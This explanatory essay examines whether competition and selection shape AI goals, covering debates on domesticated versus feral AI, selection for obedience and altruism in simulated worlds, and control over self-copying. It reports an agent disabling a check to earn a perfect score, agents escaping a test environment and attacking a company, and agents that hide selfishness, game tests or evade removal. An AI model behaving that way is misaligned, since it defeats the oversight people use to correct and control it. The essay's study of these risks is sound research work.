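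Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Typical Darwinian cases involve small random changes that pass from parent to offspring. AI development is less Darwinian because developers make large planned changes, copy ideas from rival companies and, above all, choose what to keep based on some idea of what they want.

Biologists usually count animals as domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems fully qualify, because OpenAI's GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and having them compete. But domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could do the same with AI.

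According to this reply, selection still makes AI goals predictable. But if people decide which agents spread, as breeders do with animals, a forecaster should study what companies, customers and regulators want rather than what would help an agent survive in the wild.

Competition could still force breeders to produce agents they don't want. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became much safer despite fierce competition among companies and countries. Passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

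They concede that AI is different in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, as they can with a reactor, and nobody fully understands how it works. On the second point, they note that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The results were sometimes bad, and potato breeders often ended up with poisonous varieties. The example shows that breeders can control every act of reproduction and still get a dangerous trait they never chose, although the trait in this case was not selfishness.

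A capable agent might also hide its selfishness from the breeder. Boudry and Friederich find this objection close to circular, since an agent must already be selfish to have anything to hide. But selection can start with only a few such agents. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidates are docile, 90 are openly selfish and 10 hide their selfishness. A test for docility removes the 90 openly selfish agents, and the share of agents hiding their selfishness rises only from 1% to 1.1%. If those agents also do 5% better at something the breeder wants, this becomes the earlier case in which a rare kind needs 189 generations to take over.

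Boudry and Friederich add that developers would have to overlook the trend throughout that time, and say they know of no good reason to expect this. Their argument is strong for models that companies replace every six months, because 189 generations would take almost a century. It is much weaker for agents that rewrite themselves every few minutes.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues renewed the argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their breeder scenario matches what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, and their ecosystem scenario matches blind selection. Tierra, an early example of an ecosystem, was a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, then parasites that lived off those parasites. Müller and colleagues think AI systems that can evolve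 may become dangerous long before they match human intelligence.

They also doubt that domestication will keep AI under control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which did not affect whether people could control them. But developers breed AI for intelligence, and humans control animals through their superior intelligence.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. PNAS published a shorter version in July as *Domesticated, not feral*. The chess example counts against the idea that a wish to dominate comes automatically with skill. But chess skill doesn't help an AI break into computers or persuade people, which are the abilities that would make it hard to control.

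The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and alter an AI model whose developer has published its weights, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry points out that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan, and their breeds developed in many different directions. If people alter AI systems in the same way, the systems are less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

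Even if a company selects agents for obedience, website operators may later favour those that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those that get past filters. Boudry compares this to cigarettes, whose makers wanted them to be addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. He is right about where the blame lies, but that doesn't change the prediction that agents will get better at holding attention if website operators keep the ones that hold it longest.

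The Darwin Gödel Machine is another disputed case. Müller and colleagues think such systems are moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry correctly notes that people set all the benchmarks. Yet one of the machine's agents earned a perfect score by disabling a check, so people rewarded something they did not want even though they controlled the scoring and the copying.

Müller and colleagues make this point more generally in their July reply. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and rare disasters are easy to miss. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses, it has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

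### What counts as a goal

The July reply also claims that deception, whether it comes from evolution or from training, could give AI systems power over people and eventually let them copy themselves. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks this confuses two meanings of "goal". An animal has lasting drives that it carries from one situation to the next, tied to a sense of self and a wish to stay alive, while a computer program has a narrow target for the current task only. In Boudry's view, a language model that appears to deceive is imitating people who deceive, and the deception does nothing to help the model spread.

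Readers objected that AI agents now pursue goals for an hour or more. One cited the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

That is a narrow target of the kind Boudry describes, with no obvious link to survival, yet it was enough to lead hundreds of agents to attack a real company. An agent can consistently pursue a target without any interest in its own future, so the absence of animal-like drives is less reassuring than Boudry suggests.

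### What both sides fear

Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for that case and expect such systems to resist being switched off. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute that publicized the April paper, reports that Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over the copying of AI systems.

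They also agree on why feral systems would be hard to get rid of. Suppose 1,000 of a million rogue copies are good at evading removal, and each clean-up destroys 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evaders.

| | Ordinary copies | Evaders | Evaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clean-up | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| After two | 100 | 250 | 71% |
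| After three | 1 | 125 | 99% |

If the survivors then multiply, nearly all the new copies will be evaders, much as antibiotics have favoured resistant bacteria. This selection makes evasion very predictable, but we can't tell from it what else the surviving copies will want.

Boudry doesn't think feral AI would be catastrophic. He notes that computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. In a footnote, he acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but he attributes this to humans being so much more intelligent than their prey. Feral AI would face other AI systems as well as people, but this helps only if the well-behaved systems are about as capable as the feral ones.

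One reader of the essay pointed out that feral dogs are more aggressive than pets, but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped AI facing competition might likewise keep much of what its makers selected for, at least for a while.

The main remaining disagreement is about how close such an escape is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose assessing whether an AI model and the system around it can evolve, as well as testing what the model can do.

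### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Competition for human approval already exists, though an ecosystem of AI agents is still hypothetical. Batu El and James Zou tested the effects of this competition in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). "Moloch" is the writer Scott Alexander's name for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice what they value.

El and Zou had two small language models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about the news. Another language model played the members of the audience and chose between competing texts. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning texts and, in a second version, also on the audience's explanations of its choices. Finally, they checked the texts for false or harmful content.

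| Setting | Gain from training | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% in sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% in vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% in engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The increases appeared even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is a relative increase, so it could mean that disinformation went from 1% of posts to 2.9%, or from 20% to 58%.

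These results help show when Boudry and Friederich's comparison with aviation applies. Competition seems to make AI safer when the people choosing can see the harm, and less safe otherwise. Airlines compete on safety because everyone hears about a plane crash. But a reader who sees only a sales pitch can't tell that it is false, and the experiment had no unhappy customers who returned the product or warned their friends.

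The experiment shows a change in behaviour, but not clearly a change in goals. A model may have learned to say whatever its audience likes, even when it is false, or it may have learned to exaggerate to any audience. Both habits would produce the same winning texts. Researchers could distinguish them by giving the trained models an audience that rewards accuracy. A model that had learned to please its audience should become more honest, while one that had learned to exaggerate should keep exaggerating.

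Anyone who knew what the audience liked could have predicted the direction of the change without studying the original models. But these were small models that gradient training pushed towards winning texts, so they did not need to understand the competition.

### Agents that can see what wins

Competition can act on goals only if they affect who wins. A forager that wants green squares collects less food when the food grows on grey rock, so selection removes it. A much more capable agent could want green squares and still survive, because it might notice that agents with plenty of food win. It could gather food, outlast its rivals, and then paint the rocks green.

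Suppose three agents of this kind compete. One wants only to spread, another wants green squares, and the third wants people to flourish. Each works out that the best plan for the next hundred years is to gain resources and allies, so they all behave the same way and grow at the same rate. An observer who understands the competition can predict their behaviour very well, but has no idea what the winner will do once rivals no longer threaten it. As agents get better at seeing what wins, their behaviour during the contest becomes easier to predict but reveals less about their goals.

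Agents' behavior may not reveal their goals, which is a problem for both sides of the debate about selfishness. Agents in an ecosystem might act ruthlessly to achieve goals that people would approve of, and agents under a breeder's control might be docile because that serves goals people would hate.

It also matters whether the competition ends. Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent systems would let a slow, unguided process decide their future when they could plan their own development. If one system defeated all its rivals, or if they all agreed to stop competing, selection would no longer shape their goals. The survivors could then keep whatever goals they happened to have for a very long time.

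### The cost of loyal successors

Waiting to pursue a goal works only if the goal survives the wait. An agent that replaces itself with better versions has to make sure that each one still wants the same thing, which could take a lot of resources. An agent that wants only to spread can leave much of this checking to selection, because successors that lose the wish to spread will leave few copies.

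The size of the disadvantage depends mostly on whether keeping the original goal sets an agent back once or in every generation. The table uses invented figures for the setback. It shows the number of agents that still hold the original goal, as a percentage of the number there would have been with no setback.

| Cost of keeping the goal | After 100 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
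| 2%, paid once | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1% of each generation's growth | 90% | 61% |
| 2% of each generation's growth | 13% | 0.004% |
| No checks, but 1% of successors lose the goal each generation | 37% | 0.7% |

The goal can survive almost any amount of competition if it puts agents at a disadvantage only once. If it puts them at a 2% disadvantage in every generation, competition eventually replaces it, and forecasters could again predict agents' goals by asking which goals win.

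Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Software can easily preserve its goals by making exact copies of itself, but an agent that never changes will fall behind rivals that improve. The hard part is making successors that are more capable and still loyal. Humans have not solved that problem for AI, and Tallinn expected a rapidly improving AI to face it too. A very capable agent might find a general solution that works for every later successor, or it might face a new version of the problem with each improvement, since each successor would be harder for its maker to understand.

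Distance could make this worse. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagined a giant artificial mind that wants to settle another star system. Because signals take years to get there, it would have to send a successor that mostly thinks for itself, and it might decide not to if it expected the successor's goals to drift too far. Millidge suggests that the reliability of such successors would limit how far any single set of values could spread.

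### Could competition produce recognizable values?

Millidge is more hopeful than Hendrycks about what competition does to values. He considers a future with perhaps trillions of competing AI systems. Many people fear that this competition would remove every value except the drive to reproduce, but Millidge thinks something must be wrong with that prediction, because human values also came out of brutal competition.

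Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. One reason is that energy spent on one ability is not available for another, so organisms specialize. Each species also creates opportunities for others, including species that live off it. When one kind becomes very common, other kinds benefit from getting better at countering it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because how well a type does depends on how common it is.

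In a standard model of animal conflict, two animals meet over food worth 4 points. Some animals always fight, and others always give way to a fighter. Two fighters each win half the time, and the loser is injured and loses 10 points, so they average −3. A fighter takes all 4 points from an animal that gives way, and two animals that both avoid fighting share the food and get 2 each. Fighting therefore earns more than giving way when fighters are rare, but less when they are common. The model predicts that the population will settle at 40% fighters, where both types average 1.2 points.

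Competition makes the eventual proportion of fighters predictable here, whatever the starting proportion. But it doesn't let us predict whether any particular animal will be a fighter. Similarly, someone might correctly predict that 40% of AI agents will be aggressive and still not know what to expect from a particular agent.

Millidge also argues that competition produces cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who don't. Friendship helps animals survive when they are in trouble. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy may stop one member of a group from becoming too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into teachable ideas like justice and honour. Millidge thinks competing AI systems might arrive at similar values. Language models have already learned the human versions well from their training data.

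He says this depends on certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, or the strongest has no reason to cooperate. They need to gain from trade, communicate well, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. Their computing power must also be limited, because a rule such as "don't steal" saves people from working out each time whether they would get away with it. An agent that could always do the calculation would have less need for the rule.

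Byrnes objects that an agent may cooperate only to get something else. The self-interested language models in Zhu and colleagues' donation game seemed to do this once others could comment on them publicly.

This objection is strongest where Millidge's last condition fails. Evolution gave people feelings like loyalty partly because their ancestors couldn't calculate the long-term effects of everything they did. A very capable agent may not need this shortcut, and it would then stop cooperating as soon as doing so benefited it more. Millidge accepts much of this, and describes a possible civilization of AI systems that cooperate constantly but have no values in the usual sense and endlessly calculate when to betray one another.

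Millidge notes that AI systems might inspect one another's code and internal states. If so, an agent that was only waiting for a good moment to cheat could not hide that intention, and others might refuse to deal with it. The easiest way to pass such an inspection might be to have no wish to cheat. Competition would then select for goals directly instead of through behaviour, making them much easier to predict.

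But the agents would care mainly about how they treated partners who mattered to them. A society of AI systems could be full of honesty and friendship and still treat people as people treat ravens. Millidge has only tentative suggestions for preventing this. One is to include as many well-aligned members as possible in the first large population of AI systems, so that they could join forces against the rest. Another is to connect human brains to computers so that people could take part in the AI society. The first suggestion would work only if the early population still mattered much later, but predicting AI goals from competition requires that it doesn't.

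### Can good values afford to compete?

In a 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the worry that good values might lose in the long run to values better suited to winning. Kindness to people who have something to offer can benefit the giver in return, but kindness to those who can never return it leaves the giver with fewer resources to compete.

A small cost can leave an AI system far behind its rivals over time. Suppose one system reinvests all its income and grows by 5% a year, while another gives a tenth of its income to people who can offer nothing in return and grows by 4.5%. If they start at the same size, the generous system will be 62% as large as the other after 100 years and less than 1% as large after 1,000 years.

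The generous system could instead reinvest everything now and help people later. It would then keep up with its rival, and its good values would survive for the same reason that a wish for green squares might. But it would have to behave exactly like its rival until the competition ended. People who needed help in the meantime would not get it, and nobody could tell from its behaviour that its values were any better.

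Competitors could avoid this if they all agreed to give away a tenth of their income. Each would then grow by 4.5%, so none would fall behind the others by being generous. But they would need some way to check that everyone was giving, and to stop newcomers who had not joined the agreement.

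## Selecting agents for safe goals

Such an agreement would be easier to keep if most of the agents already wanted to keep it. The people running an evolutionary search decide which agents reproduce, so they could try to select for agents with this desire before releasing any of them.

In 2010, David Chalmers found the values of evolved AI particularly worrying, because systems shaped by their own success at reproducing are unlikely to defer to another species. But he thought developers would have some control if they kept the agents that acted as they wished. He recommended doing this in virtual worlds, where people could study the agents before giving them access to the real world.

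Chalmers also mentioned that selecting for intelligence alone might produce good values. This could happen if intelligence brings rationality with it and if Kant was right that a fully rational being would be moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could want anything. If Hume was right, developers have to select for values separately.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists evolutionary selection among the possible ways to give an AI the goals its makers want. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains the reasoning that because humans evolved to have values that humans find desirable, people could perhaps breed digital agents with desirable values. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since any evolved species would probably approve of its own values.

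Bostrom objected that a powerful search may find an agent that passes the stated test without fulfilling its intention. He also objected that the search discards most of the minds it creates, some of which may matter morally. He wrote that nature may be a great experimentalist, but its experiments would never pass an ethics review (Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*). A search that replaces half of its 1,000 agents in each of 10,000 generations discards five million of them. Chalmers thought that if such agents were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, and he suggested slowing it down instead.

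The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide, thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty of giving an AI good values. Davis argues that an AI that can manipulate people must understand what they consider moral, and he doesn't see why it would then be hard to make the AI follow that morality. He would tell it to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate them. This proposal suits a system that has read their biographies better than one that evolved from random weights. Understanding morality would also help an agent that doesn't care about morality pass a moral test.

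### Rewarding obedience

In a world where agents compete for virtual food, it isn't clear what good behaviour would be. Ngo therefore suggested in *Multi-agent safety* that developers should try to make agents want to obey humans, instead of rewarding particular useful acts. People or their avatars would give instructions in the simulation, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions need not resemble anything people want done in reality, but they should come very directly from humans so that agents can grasp what they should obey. Ngo thinks people didn't evolve to care about inclusive genetic fitness because the concept was too abstract for their motivational systems to acquire easily.

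The instructions should also often oppose what the agents already want. In an invented example that shows why, three agents each receive 1,000 instructions, and in one version of the training nearly all of these happen to lead to food.

| What the agent wants | Obeys when 950 instructions lead to food | Obeys when 500 do |
|---|---|---|
| Food now | 95% | 50% |
| To obey | 100% | 100% |
| Food in the long run, knowing that disobedience will cost it food | 100% | 100% |

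Opposing instructions widen the gap between the obedient agent and the impatient one from 5 percentage points to 50, so selection can remove the impatient agent quickly. But they don't separate the obedient agent from the patient one.

In Ngo's example of the AI chief executive, an agent that already wants resources needs only one extra inference to see that pretending to obey will bring it more of them later. Ngo thought the agent was more likely to make this inference than to give up its old goal. A commenter pointed out that the same could happen when agents learn to follow instructions.

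Ngo replied that the timing was different. Training for the chief executive's job might begin when 99% of all training was over, while training in obedience could begin after perhaps 20%, before the older goals were so firmly established. The instructions could also work against those goals, which would be much harder to do in a real company. He agreed that the problem was still a concern.

Obedience training can also start too early. *Superintelligence 20* quotes Bostrom's warning that an unintelligent agent may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its goals. Training would have to start after agents can understand what an instruction from a human is, but before they can see that obeying is a good way to get something else. Nobody knows whether such a period exists or how long it would last.

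Scoring creates other difficulties. One commenter imagined telling agents to jump and keeping those that stayed off the ground longest, which would produce agents that leap off cliffs or climb trees. Ngo meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction, but an automatic score can only measure something like time off the ground. The same commenter noted that if every agent obeys a voice from the sky, an agent could benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that distrust any instruction not in the exact format their human instructors use. Such agents might ignore a person who phrased a request differently.

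Ngo later looked for ways to select for obedience without scoring it directly. In one design, a planner and a worker share a reward. The planner gets detailed instructions for a task it can't do alone, while the worker can act but receives only short commands from the planner. The instructions change partway through, so a worker that keeps following its own idea of the task does badly. Each worker trains with many planners, so it can't just learn one planner's habits. Ngo hoped that for every unwanted goal a worker might acquire, there would be some task where pursuing that goal worked less well than following commands. He acknowledged that workers might learn to obey artificial planners but not people.

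Ngo calls these proposals "speculative brainstorming" in *Shaping safer goals*, the introduction to the series. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combines his idea with transparency tools, which let people examine what happens inside an agent. Tools like these would be needed to tell the patient food seeker from the obedient agent.

### Raising agents in closed worlds

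Cannell, who argued that evolution had solved its own alignment problem, wants engineers to copy the solution. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he proposes raising brain-like agents in simulated societies, measuring how altruistic they become, improving their design and repeating the process. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a closed world for testing agents.

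The agents would start out selfish. Their initial goal would be empowerment, meaning their own ability to influence the future, because this drives them to learn even when clear rewards are rare. To compete and cooperate, they must predict what other agents will do, so they also learn what others want. The designers then have to connect this knowledge to each agent's own goals, so that it begins to want what the others want.

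Making that connection is difficult because nobody can predict which of an agent's billions of artificial neurons will represent the wishes of others. Cannell thinks brains solve a similar problem with crude inborn detectors. A baby's inborn face detector recognizes little more than a smiley face, but it tends to be active at the same time as the much better face circuits the baby is learning. This correlation lets older parts of the brain find and connect to those circuits. Engineers could do something similar by finding the relevant circuit in one trained agent, simplifying it, and building it into the next agents as their crude detector.

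It also matters when an agent becomes altruistic. If this happens too early, the agent may not learn enough about the world or about others, and if it happens too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish.

To measure altruism, designers would create situations in which one agent's choices strongly affect others. Panels of people with access to the agent's thoughts would score the choices, and simpler AI systems would learn to predict the scores so that testing could expand. In the most ambitious test, an agent wins magical powers. It can give up its own life to revive and empower all the other agents, or it can rule the world forever without them. Designers could then copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

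Cannell thinks these tests will work only if the agents don't know about them. Their worlds would have magic instead of computers, so the agents would lack even the idea of a simulation, and they would never see the judges' scores. He worries more about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, which would spoil the measurement. He would give the agents beliefs without a final judgement, or with one that has little to do with altruism. His historical example is the Aztec afterlife, which had a special paradise for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases.

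Cannell also partly answers Bostrom's moral objection by suggesting that designers could archive every agent of moral worth and revive it later. He estimates that storing a human-sized mind of about 10 terabytes would cost roughly $100 a year, and that running one might eventually take only about $10 of electricity a year. Archiving an agent doesn't undo what it suffered during the test, though he suggests that designers might avoid or fake some of the pain.

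### How realistic must the world be?

Peter McCluskey's *Blog post review* was more positive about the closed worlds than about the plan for making agents altruistic. He was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority. He mainly questioned whether they could afford a realistic enough society. A small village might expose many kinds of psychopathy, but it would not show how an agent treats outsiders, and humans could well be outsiders to an AI. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours.

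Cannell replied that a large world need not take much more computing power than a small one, because a simulation can compute only what its agents observe. The agents' minds would use nearly all the computing resources, and they could share most of their memory. McCluskey remained sceptical that this would let large populations run on little computing power. A reader of the review doubted that computing power was the main obstacle, since the test also needs other agents with human-like minds, and nobody yet knows how to make those.

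McCluskey and Cannell came closer to agreement on whether agents would resist having their goals changed. McCluskey had expected resistance if developers waited too long to change them. Cannell answered that the agents would not know they had developers or that anyone could modify their minds. McCluskey thought agents might still notice changes in behaviour, but on reflection he saw no likely way for them to resist. Cannell also objected to the review's contrast between helping others and conquering the world. He argued that a well-meaning agent might seize power to prevent a worse one from doing so, and that it should be judged by what it did afterwards.

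McCluskey's worry about virtue signalling is harder to answer. Human altruism mixes concern for others with a wish to look good, and agents that acquire altruism the way humans did may acquire both. Such an agent would treat people well wherever they could check the results. McCluskey's test case is uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. An agent that wanted to look good might persuade people that the copies were faithful when something important was missing.

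Keeping the agents ignorant of the judges also offers less protection than it seems to, because the designers use the judges' scores to decide which designs to keep. Cannell says that the agents can't learn to please the judges because they never see the scores. That is true of each agent during its life, but a design that happens to produce good behaviour only in test-like situations will still do well in the selection process, even if none of its agents ever suspects a test.

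### Why selection breeds for the test

A test score depends partly on the quality people care about and partly on everything else that helps an agent score well. If both parts follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score can be written as:

score = ρ × quality + √(1 − ρ²) × everything else

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the quality. If developers test 1,000 agents and keep the best, its score will typically be about 3.2. On average, that agent will have:

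| Correlation (ρ) | Quality people care about | Everything else that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

An imperfect test is therefore still useful. But selection also increases any other traits that raise the score, and repeating the process with fresh variation can increase them further. Many of these traits may be harmless, such as familiarity with a certain style of question. The danger arises if they include recognizing the test and behaving differently during it.

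This has already happened in a population of programs too simple to intend it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

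The rate of reproduction stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they met those inputs. He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment, but some organisms still passed by using their faster method at random, only part of the time. An organism that used it half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the main population and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

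Selection had removed the organisms that copied quickly in the test and kept those that copied quickly only elsewhere. Cannell's agents would be far more complicated, so they would have many more ways to respond to some feature of a simulated world that the real one lacks.

The natural remedy is to test agents in many different settings. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes AI researcher Richard Loosemore's argument that an AI that was taught certain values and acts on them in many contexts probably holds them. Cheating did become harder when Ofria varied the inputs, which supports Loosemore up to a point, but developers still can't safely include a real chance to take power in the tests.

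### A simulation of imperfect tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models what happens when people repeatedly use an imperfect test to select AI systems. Each simulated system is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks on the test and another for its true value to the world. A system's test score is an average of how good its beliefs look, weighted by how strongly each question activates them.

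A system's chance of being copied is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its test score and β sets how strict the selection is. With β = 15, a score 0.1 higher makes a system about 4.5 times as likely to be copied. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well on the test but has negative true value. The term does not imply any intention to deceive.

If the two numbers follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the share of beliefs that start out deceptive is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π). That is 25% when the test is useless (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ = 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. Eicher ran the simplest version without mutation 50 times at each setting. With a useless test, the deceptive share ended at 34.7% and the average true value at −0.03. With a perfect test, there were no deceptive beliefs and the average true value was 0.40.

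The final test scores ranged only from 0.39 to 0.43 across all the settings, so no one could have told the perfect test from the useless one by the scores alone.

A later version drew beliefs from benign, deceptive and neutral groups. Benign and deceptive beliefs scored equally well on the test on average, and neutral ones scored worse. Selection therefore favoured the first two groups over the neutral one but could not separate benign beliefs from deceptive ones. When the three groups were about equally common at the start, the average true value ended at almost exactly zero.

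When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The two figures measure different things, because some beliefs from the neutral group also look good but have negative value, so they count as deceptive from the start. Eicher nevertheless presents the difference as a troubling increase.

Mutation let selection keep finding beliefs that tested better. With strict selection (β = 15), it raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value remained slightly below zero, at −0.083, a little lower than the −0.058 under weak selection.

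Eicher then tried to improve the testing. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and average true value fell by 0.060. A test that gradually became better at detecting true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell by 0.101. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, raising true value by 0.122 and reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points. Test scores did not change significantly (−0.006), although Eicher lists better scores among the benefits in the conclusion.

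Eicher didn't test these measures two at a time, so it isn't clear whether the combination needs all three. The beliefs are also pairs of numbers that act independently, unlike anything in a real network. The main limitation for developers is that Eicher assumes a test that keeps getting better at detecting true value, and they would have to work out how to build one.

### Control and creativity

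Stricter tests can also defeat the purpose of the search. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. Open-ended search is attractive because it may produce things nobody would have thought of, but it is hard to write safety rules for such things in advance.

Suppose a safety test wrongly rejects 10% of harmless new designs, and a useful invention depends on ten such designs in a row. Only about 35% of the paths to that invention will survive the test (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A looser test would keep more of them but also let through a larger number of dangerous designs. Competing developers will be tempted to loosen the test. Eicher makes a similar point about the improved test that lowered scores, calling the loss "an economically destructive choice".

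The problem is especially awkward for Clune's AI-generating algorithms, because the more such a system succeeds in surprising people, the less they can rely on rules written in advance. Developers could let the search propose anything but restrict what gets built, run or copied.

### Keeping copying under human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Müller and colleagues on the danger of letting AI systems copy themselves without human control.

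This control is fairly easy to arrange in an evolutionary search, because the search program can do all the copying, as it does with the foragers in the grid world. If agents instead have a "reproduce" action, as in the simulated ecosystem with 60,000 agents, selection directly favours those that use it whenever they can. Agents that never copy themselves are less likely to develop a drive to do so, although any agent that can influence its own score can still influence how often it is copied.

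Control is much harder outside the laboratory. Developers would have to protect model weights from theft, know how many copies are running, limit which agents can start other agents, and watch the stored memories and prompts that agents pass on. Developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up most of this control, because nobody can recall every copy.

The control can prevent a population explosion without being perfect. Suppose 100 copies escape, and each makes an average of 0.9 further copies before someone removes it. The escaped population will shrink and die out after making about 900 new copies. If each makes an average of 1.1 copies, the 50th generation will have almost 12,000.

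But each new copy could also have a change that makes removal harder. If one copy in 10,000 has such a change, the chance that at least one of 900 new copies has it is about 9%. Faster removal would reduce this risk. If each copy made only 0.5 further copies on average before removal, only about 100 new copies would ever appear, and the chance would be about 1%.

Chalmers suggested that early AI systems could have a strong aversion to creating further systems, which would give people time to study each generation before allowing the next. This internal safeguard would still help if some external controls failed. However, the aversion is itself a goal, so developers would have to instil it and check that it was genuine, with all the difficulties that Ngo's commenters raised about obedience. It would also need to survive any later selection, and selection outside human control would strongly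 favour systems without it.

Control over copying lets people stop a line of agents, but they still have to know which lines to stop. A capable agent may persuade them that it deserves more copies, or may be so profitable that they don't look closely. Control over copying also doesn't protect discarded agents unless whoever runs the search accepts some duty towards them.

Ofria could delete any organism, but his population still evolved the trait he was trying to prevent. He finally prevented it by watching what the organisms did in the main population instead of relying on a separate test. With AI systems that could do serious harm, people would need to detect the problem and remove every copy before the harm was done.
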